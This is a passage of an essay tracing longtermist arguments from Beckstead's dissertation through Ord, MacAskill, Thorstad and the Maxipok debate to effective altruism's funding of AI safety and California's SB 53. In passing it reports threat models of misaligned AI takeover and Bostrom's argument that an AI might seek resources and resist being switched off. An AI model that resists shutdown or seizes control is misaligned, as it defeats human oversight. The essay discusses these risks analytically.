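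That case is strong, but it is much more limited than Beckstead's. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life saved, bednets could save as many for $32 million. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore pay for cheap reductions in risk but has no reason to put them ahead of everything else.

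Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He gives about one in 10 to AI that does not share human values, one in 30 to engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and one in 10,000 to all natural risks combined. These figures are rough judgments. In 2024 he said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them.

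### If the risk never falls

A high risk sounds like a reason to care more about reducing it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it can be the opposite. He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord and Tom Adamczewski, in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. If humanity gets through the present century, it can then expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*. So the gain, in centuries, is:

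*f* × *r* × 1/*r* = *f*

Removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Suppose we remove a tenth. If the risk is one in six, our chance of survival rises by one in 60, and survival is worth six centuries. If the risk is one in 1,000, our chance rises by one in 10,000, but survival is worth 1,000 centuries. Either way we gain a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century, which is no more than Beckstead's example of making the present century go twice as well.

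Beckstead calculated that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk adds 10,000 expected years. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the same reduction adds about five hours.

The difference comes from what the two calculations assume about later centuries. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years at a constant level of risk, that risk would have to be about one in two million per century. Anyone who accepts both Ord's estimate for this century and Beckstead's for the long run must therefore expect the risk to fall enormously. Beckstead saw that his argument needed something like this. He writes that if a long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk per century is extremely small, perhaps through better surveillance technology or political institutions, but he doesn't show that reaching it is likely.

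Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall very low the "time of perils" hypothesis. He finds it the most plausible of the ways he considers to defend the high value of reducing risk, but he thinks the evidence for it is poor. The risk would have to fall soon and by a lot. If it stayed at one in six for another 50 centuries, humanity would have about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving them. If it fell straight after this century, but only to one in 10,000 per century, a one-in-a-million reduction now would add just one year in expectation.

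The obvious reply is that the argument works even if we aren't confident that risk will fall. Nearly all of Beckstead's 10,000 years come from a one-in-10,000 chance of an extremely long future, so Thorstad would need to show that such a future is far less likely than that, which is hard to do for any prediction so far ahead. But this reply makes the argument look more like the devil's offers at the deathbed, because a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, multiplied by a one-in-10,000 chance that the long future follows, is a one-in-ten-billion chance of 100 trillion years. Ord's version avoids this problem because it assumes that humanity has a good chance of making itself safe, but Thorstad questions that assumption.

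### *What We Owe the Future*

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) argues that the long-term future is one key moral priority among others. This is a weaker thesis than the strong longtermism he and Greaves had defended, which he leaves to an appendix.

In the endnotes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill credits Beckstead with coining the term "trajectory change" and says he has narrowed its meaning with Beckstead's permission. Beckstead's use of the term included preventing extinction, but MacAskill uses it only for lasting changes to the average value of civilization over time. He calls efforts to make civilization last longer "civilisational safeguarding".

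To judge how much a change matters in the long run, MacAskill asks about its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse the change makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which things would otherwise have been different. Suppose a reform improves the world by 2 units a year and lasts 500 years, but someone else would have achieved it 100 years later anyway. Its contingency is one fifth, so its long-run value is 2 × 500 × 1/5, or 200 units.

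MacAskill says that he and Aron Vallinder created this framework and that Teruji Thomas developed it further. It resembles Beckstead's discussion of Edison and the Constitution, and MacAskill also uses the Constitution as an example. But social scientists had long studied path dependence, and Beckstead cites their work, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing from Beckstead.

The book's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill argues was not inevitable. He thinks it more likely than not that if history were rerun a hundred times, between 10 and 90 of the reruns would reach today's level of technology with at least 1% of the world's people enslaved. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows about such questions. An earlier draft used studies that claimed to find effects of slavery centuries later, but after critics attacked the studies' methods,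 MacAskill commissioned a review and removed the studies.

Lock-in matters so much to MacAskill because it could make a change last far longer than anything in history. He compares history to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Eric Schliesser (2022) quotes this passage at the start of a critical discussion in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. One of MacAskill's examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until Confucianism won official support under the Han dynasty and shaped Chinese government for some two thousand years. Even that dominance ended, and dictators die, are overthrown by rivals, or have successors who change course. Advanced AI could remove some of these limits, because software doesn't age and can copy itself exactly. A ruler might use it to enforce one set of values indefinitely. Beckstead's account lacked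 this sort of mechanism. MacAskill puts the chance of value lock-in this century above 10%, and the chance that it happens eventually, if civilization survives long enough, above 80%.

MacAskill is less worried about catastrophe than Ord. He puts the risk that civilization ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, plus about 3% for a takeover by misaligned AI. But he says their biggest disagreement is about how good the future will be if humanity survives. Ord thinks that if we avoid major catastrophe over the next few centuries, we have roughly an even chance of getting close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks the odds are much lower, and he expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 1% of what it could.

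Beckstead and Bostrom disagreed about whether to prioritise preventing catastrophe or improving the future, and Ord's and MacAskill's estimates also differ. If the best feasible future scores 100 and extinction scores zero, MacAskill's figures put the value of survival below 1, so improving the future could add more than 99. Ord's put it at around 50 or more, so improvement could add at most about 50. MacAskill concludes that trajectory changes, which improve the future, have over a hundred times the potential upside of safeguarding civilisation. He admits, though, that it is often less clear how to make progress on them, and Beckstead had warned that a bigger problem isn't always a better one to work on.

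### A world government that does more harm than good

Beckstead pictured a trajectory as a set of graphs, and Ord turned this picture into a mathematical model in "Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory". He plots the value of humanity at each moment, *v*(*t*), and takes the total value of the future to be the area under the curve up to humanity's end. An "advancement" moves the curve earlier, a "speed-up" compresses it, a "gain" raises it by a fixed amount, and an "enhancement" multiplies its height. If humanity is very likely to survive, a permanent 1% enhancement is worth about as much as cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

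The model also shows why the value of faster progress is hard to judge. Suppose we bring all future progress forward by a year. If something external, such as the last stars burning out, will end civilization on a fixed date, humanity gets an extra year at its most advanced level. But if a dangerous technology will end civilization, and that technology also arrives a year earlier, humanity gains nothing.

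In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi use a different calculation to argue against Maxipok. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing, and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action's effect on expected value is:

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

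The first part comes from changing the risk, and the second from changing how good the future is if humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi then imagine a time when small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

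| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The lower risk adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, so the world government does net harm, but Maxipok recommends it anyway.

The result depends on the size of the risk and how long the harm lasts. If the risk were one in 30, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, the world government would still be slightly worse, at 0.95 against 0.967. If it removed a risk of one in six, it would be clearly better. At a risk of 1%, the government does net harm only if the 5% loss continues for more than a fifth of humanity's future. By this way of counting, a tyranny that lasted 100 million years out of a billion would be worth accepting. The case against Maxipok therefore relies heavily on lock-in, and MacAskill and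 Assadi spend a section arguing that it could happen. They expect AI to make permanent institutions possible. They also think that whoever first settles a star system may be able to defend it indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances.

### Do futures divide into good and bad?

MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's 2013 reply to Beckstead as the best defence of Maxipok. They call the idea Dichotomy and define it strictly, as the claim that whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If that were true, hardly anything except the chance of catastrophe would be worth trying to change.

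Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations tend towards the best possible course would support Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. They also consider the argument that very rich people run out of selfish uses for money and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires have no such limit, and people with moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as filling the galaxy with temples.

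Another defence is that value has an upper limit, low enough that almost any decent future would come close to it. This fits the common feeling that a happy, peaceful world of a hundred billion people would already be about as good as we could want. But such a limit would make the value of our actions depend on how much good already exists elsewhere in the universe, which Beckstead objected to in "Our Surprising History". And suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are.

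MacAskill and Assadi are less sure about the idea that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones. If it is true, any civilization that failed to pursue those uses would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Their main answer is that different groups may control different parts of space. If only some of them use their share in the best way, the value of the future could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, and small changes in who holds power before space is divided could shift it. One critic objected that with a vast number of groups these differences would average out, so the main thing to secure would be survival until the division. But although averaging makes the total more predictable, the average would still change if one moral outlook were more common when the division took place.

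Other critics said that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked an unreasonably strong version of Maxipok. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so an occasional wrong answer does not refute it. Replacing it would require showing that another rule would usually lead to better decisions. A weaker form of Dichotomy might also be enough to support Maxipok. Perhaps most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. A world government that reduced that value by exactly 5% would then be an unusual case.

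The new advice is also harder to follow. MacAskill and Assadi want people to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that do occur, for example by temporarily banning claims on resources in space or requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. This is more specific than Beckstead's advice, which favoured broad improvements such as better education because he doubted that anyone could predict which small changes would last. As one critic pointed out, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Measures that delay such decisions are easier to defend, since people can support them without agreeing on what the best future would be.

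## How the argument reached effective altruism's work on AI risk

AI is now the danger that longtermists write about most, but it plays a very small part in Beckstead's dissertation. His first chapter names climate change, bioterrorism and nuclear war as threats to civilization, and adds "some scenarios involving dangerous future technologies" without saying which. His third chapter, which contains the main argument, has no examples involving AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for over a decade, but Beckstead cites him only for an essay on cognitive biases. The book that essay comes from, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), also contains Yudkowsky's best-known early essay on AI.

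Beckstead's dissertation does bring in AI indirectly. He says that some people who have studied the matter put the risk of such a catastrophe this century above 10%. One of his sources is a 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI was 5%, the joint highest for any cause. When Muehlhauser interviewed him in 2013, Beckstead mentioned AIs as possible successors to humanity, not as a threat to it. He said his argument would work if the future contained a very large number of successors, "such as whole brain emulations or other AIs". A whole brain emulation is a detailed computer copy of a brain. He had kept this topic short in the dissertation, partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it wasn't philosophy.

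Beckstead's dissertation gave readers a reason to care about anything that might shape the far future, but the claim that AI would shape it came from other sources.

### The debate of 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that claim soon afterwards. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI to work on making advanced AI safe. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both replied in the comments when Beckstead published his criticism of Maxipok on a web forum that Yudkowsky had started.

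Muehlhauser accepted Beckstead's emphasis on trajectory changes and argued that it directly implied a focus on AI. If superintelligence is more or less inevitable, he wrote, then almost all of our influence on the far future must come from our influence on how superintelligence develops. Someone had told him that the ripple effects of giving to a malaria charity might do more for that development than research on AI risk. He found this implausible but admitted that nobody understood ripple effects well.

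He had first written that a superintelligent "singleton", a single agent in control of the world, was inevitable. When another commenter objected that there might be many powerful AIs instead, he deleted the word and said his point didn't need it. His claim that AI will matter enormously indeed doesn't depend on a singleton, but the number of AIs affects what we should aim for. A world with many centres of power could turn out somewhat better or worse in countless ways, while a singleton's goals might determine nearly everything.

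Yudkowsky thought Beckstead's post was too abstract. He saw the future as a pass-fail test of whether people could build a stable, self-improving AI with good aims before something permanently prevented it. He said his case for this work didn't depend only on the size of the future. He also argued that as long as at least one project to reduce existential risk beat the alternatives, we could compare all projects by their effects on existential risk alone.

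That follows only if the future is close to pass-fail. Suppose one project cuts existential risk by three in a million. Another cuts it by one in a million but also makes the future five millionths better if humanity survives. The second project does about twice as much good, yet Yudkowsky's rule ranks the first higher. His rule works only if he is right about how AI will turn out, so we can't use it to show that smaller trajectory changes don't matter.

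Beckstead replied that he had been answering Bostrom, not evaluating MIRI. He said that to judge work on AI safety, he would need to know whether Yudkowsky's claims about AI were true, how well humanity would cope without extra help, how much anyone could improve its response, how much effort was already going into the problem, whether more money would be useful, and what the alternatives were. He thought the case depended more on these "messy details" than on the astronomical size of the future. He granted that AI might create sharp thresholds between success and failure, but he thought decentralized futures were possible too.

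Another commenter pressed Beckstead for examples of lasting flaws that a much wiser civilization couldn't simply fix. His first answers were defensive, and he later apologized for them. He then suggested that an early market might divide up resources according to wealth, leaving less for people who would use them well, or that a constitution might favour some groups and require too large a majority to amend. He admitted he had no quantitative argument. The first example resembles a worry in MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* about how space will be divided up. The paper also treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a key moment of lock-in.

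Beckstead soon moved closer to Muehlhauser's position. In a later forum comment, he said that in a recent talk he had recommended classifying AI under long-term "path dependence/lock in" rather than under global catastrophic risks. He was connecting AI with lock-in years before *What We Owe the Future* appeared, but MacAskill may have got the idea elsewhere, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long argued that the first superintelligence might fix the future's values.

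### Advice, grants and legislation

80,000 Hours, a careers organization that MacAskill co-founded, referred readers to chapter 3 of Beckstead's dissertation for a fuller argument that future generations matter. It also came to rank AI risk as the most pressing problem to work on. A reader could therefore go from Beckstead's calculation to a career in AI safety, although chapter 3 gives no reason to work on AI risk rather than asteroid risk.

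Beckstead began writing about AI for policymakers in 2014, when he and Ord contributed a chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. The chapter discussed AI alongside engineered pathogens. The following year he wrote an essay on the long-term significance of global catastrophes for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He argued that donors who care about the far future should also consider disasters that wouldn't kill everyone outright, because these might put civilization on a worse course from which it never fully recovers.

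Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy from 2014 to 2021, and during those years it became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its early grants included about $5.6 million in 2016 for a new centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, although its staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and $3.75 million in 2017, after an outside expert had praised some of that research. The grants to MIRI fit Beckstead's reply to Yudkowsky, because the funder's opinion of the research had improved between the two grants while the size of the future had stayed the same.

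Beckstead was only partly responsible for this. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, often discussed the argument about the far future with Beckstead while Beckstead was writing his dissertation, but did not fully accept it. In January 2014, in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, Karnofsky said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks rather than existential risks. Later that year he wrote that he gave Bostrom's argument some weight but didn't consider it robust enough to dominate his decisions. He made AI a priority in 2016, when he thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years. Muehlhauser also moved to Open Philanthropy and later led its grantmaking on AI policy.

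In 2022 Beckstead became head of the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He and his colleagues, including MacAskill, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change their estimates of how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They all resigned that November as FTX collapsed.

Beckstead now works on AI policy as co-founder and chief executive of Secure AI Project. The group was one of three sponsors of California's SB 53, according to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill. The bill required developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protected employees who report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law focuses on making these companies more transparent and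 fills a gap left by Congress.

Beckstead wants stricter rules than that. In *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, a release from Steyer's campaign, he praised the candidate for supporting mandatory safety testing before AI products go on sale, minimum safety standards, and a public fund to share AI's economic benefits. The release mentions the dangers of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. A voter could support all of these measures without caring about the far future. But a campaign release is a poor guide to someone's deepest reasons, and Beckstead may still hold the views in his dissertation.

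### A trillion lives for $100

When Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of AI safety in 2021, they assumed that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the next century. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Together these figures imply that the money would reduce the risk by:

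0.1% × 1% = one in 100,000

If $1 billion is divided into ten million lots of $100, each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, that saves a trillion lives in expectation. With 10¹⁸ it saves a million, and with 10¹⁴, the restricted estimate that gives humanity only a million more years on Earth, it saves 100. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. AI safety therefore easily passes the benefit-ratio test even on the restricted estimate, on which asteroid detection and pandemic work have trouble passing.

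The result also holds under some very pessimistic assumptions about later centuries. If extinction risk stayed at 1% a century, about 10¹² lives would be at stake, and $100 would save one of them, still 40 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. If the risk stayed at one in six a century, only about 60 billion lives would be at stake, and $100 would save 0.06 lives, a little over twice as many as bednets.

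All three inputs are judgments. The 0.1% risk was low compared with what many researchers believed, and Ord's estimate was a hundred times higher. The number of future lives depends on guesses about space settlement and later risks. The 1% is the hardest to defend, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many a billion dollars would prevent. On the restricted estimate, AI safety would still do about as well as bednets if this figure were 4,000 times too high. But that margin is irrelevant if the spending raises the risk. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, think it helped speed up the race to build powerful AI. If some safety spending raises the risk and some lowers it, the average effect could be close to zero or negative.

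In 2021 the whole field spent far less than $1 billion a year, so it was reasonable to hope that many cheap and useful projects had no funding. Since then the British government has set up an AI Security Institute, after an initial promise of £100 million for such work, and the leading AI companies have hired many more safety researchers. The next billion dollars may therefore prevent a smaller share of catastrophes than the first would have. But researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones they fear, which may make their work more useful. A donor can't determine from the 2021 figure which of these effects is larger.

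### Other explanations for the focus on AI

Judging by the dates, Beckstead's work is unlikely to have been the main reason effective altruists turned to AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the organization now called MIRI in 2000, before effective altruism existed. He argued that a superintelligent AI would not share human values unless its designers first solved a difficult technical problem. That claim, if true, is a reason to work on AI in particular, whereas the size of the future raises the stakes of every existential risk equally.

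Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the same claim to a much wider audience. It explains how an AI might rapidly improve itself, why almost any goal could lead it to seek resources and resist being switched off, and why controlling it would be hard. Muehlhauser had already read a draft when he replied to Beckstead in 2013. Because Bostrom had also written *Astronomical Waste*, readers could get both the moral argument and the argument about AI from him without reading the dissertation.

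Progress in AI probably mattered more than either philosopher from about 2016 onwards. That year, a program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and in 2022 ChatGPT gave the public a capable chatbot. Many people who had never heard of longtermism began to worry about AI, and so did some who had rejected longtermism.

Some critics attribute longtermism to its founders' early interest in transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome human limits) and to the financial interests of donors from the technology industry. The first explanation has some force, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both prominent transhumanists. The second has some basis too, since several large donors to AI safety also invested in the AI company Anthropic. But financial interest doesn't easily explain why donors would pay for research and campaigns that could lead to costly regulation of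 AI companies.

The academic work that grew out of the dissertation came to AI rather late. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves had directed, described AI as "a new focus area for us". If the philosophy of longtermism had driven the interest in AI, one would expect its main research centre to have been among the first to work on it. But the institute's list of possible catastrophes fits Beckstead's broader concern with trajectories, since it includes not only extinction but also humans losing control of their future and people using AI to create long-lived dictatorships.

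### AI safety without longtermism

If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending $100 to reduce the risk by one in a trillion saves 0.008 lives, or one life for $12,500, compared with about $4,000 for bednets. But if the risk from AI is one in 10, as Ord thinks, and the other assumptions stay the same, the cost falls to $125 per life. The two options cost the same per life saved if the risk is about 0.3%.

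Beckstead himself noticed that a case of this kind needs no astronomical numbers. He had supposed that refuges, shelters meant to help some people survive a global disaster, would look like an obvious waste of money to anyone who gave the future only modest weight. In Beckstead's comments he describes checking this with a rough calculation. He treated extinction as equivalent to losing 50 billion lives, five for each person in a population of 10 billion. He then supposed that $1 billion spent on a refuge would remove a thousandth of a 1% risk. The cost came to $2,000 for the equivalent of one life, so he said he had been wrong. (He doubted that a real refuge would work that well.)

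These sums depend heavily on timing. If an AI catastrophe were 80 years away, most people alive today would be dead before it happened, and preventing it would mainly benefit people who haven't been born. If it could happen within ten years, nearly everyone alive today is at risk. In 2025 and 2026 many forecasters came to expect AI that outperforms human experts within a few years, which would put the danger well within the lifetimes of people now living. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case on this danger to living people in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

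Others had already used shorter-term reasons to argue for preventing catastrophes. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed that effective altruists stop leading with longtermism. He argued that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe within one's lifetime was enough to justify most of the movement's recommendations. Carl Shulman had given Beckstead written feedback on his dissertation. He and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also think strong longtermism is the wrong argument to use in a democracy, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation that voters would never accept.

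Longtermism still affects how long we should be willing to wait for advanced AI. Suppose delaying it by a year would cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. In expectation, this would save 8 million of the people alive today. But about 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI would have prevented more than 8 million of those deaths, someone who cares only about people alive today should oppose the delay. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* should support the delay and be willing to wait far longer than a year.
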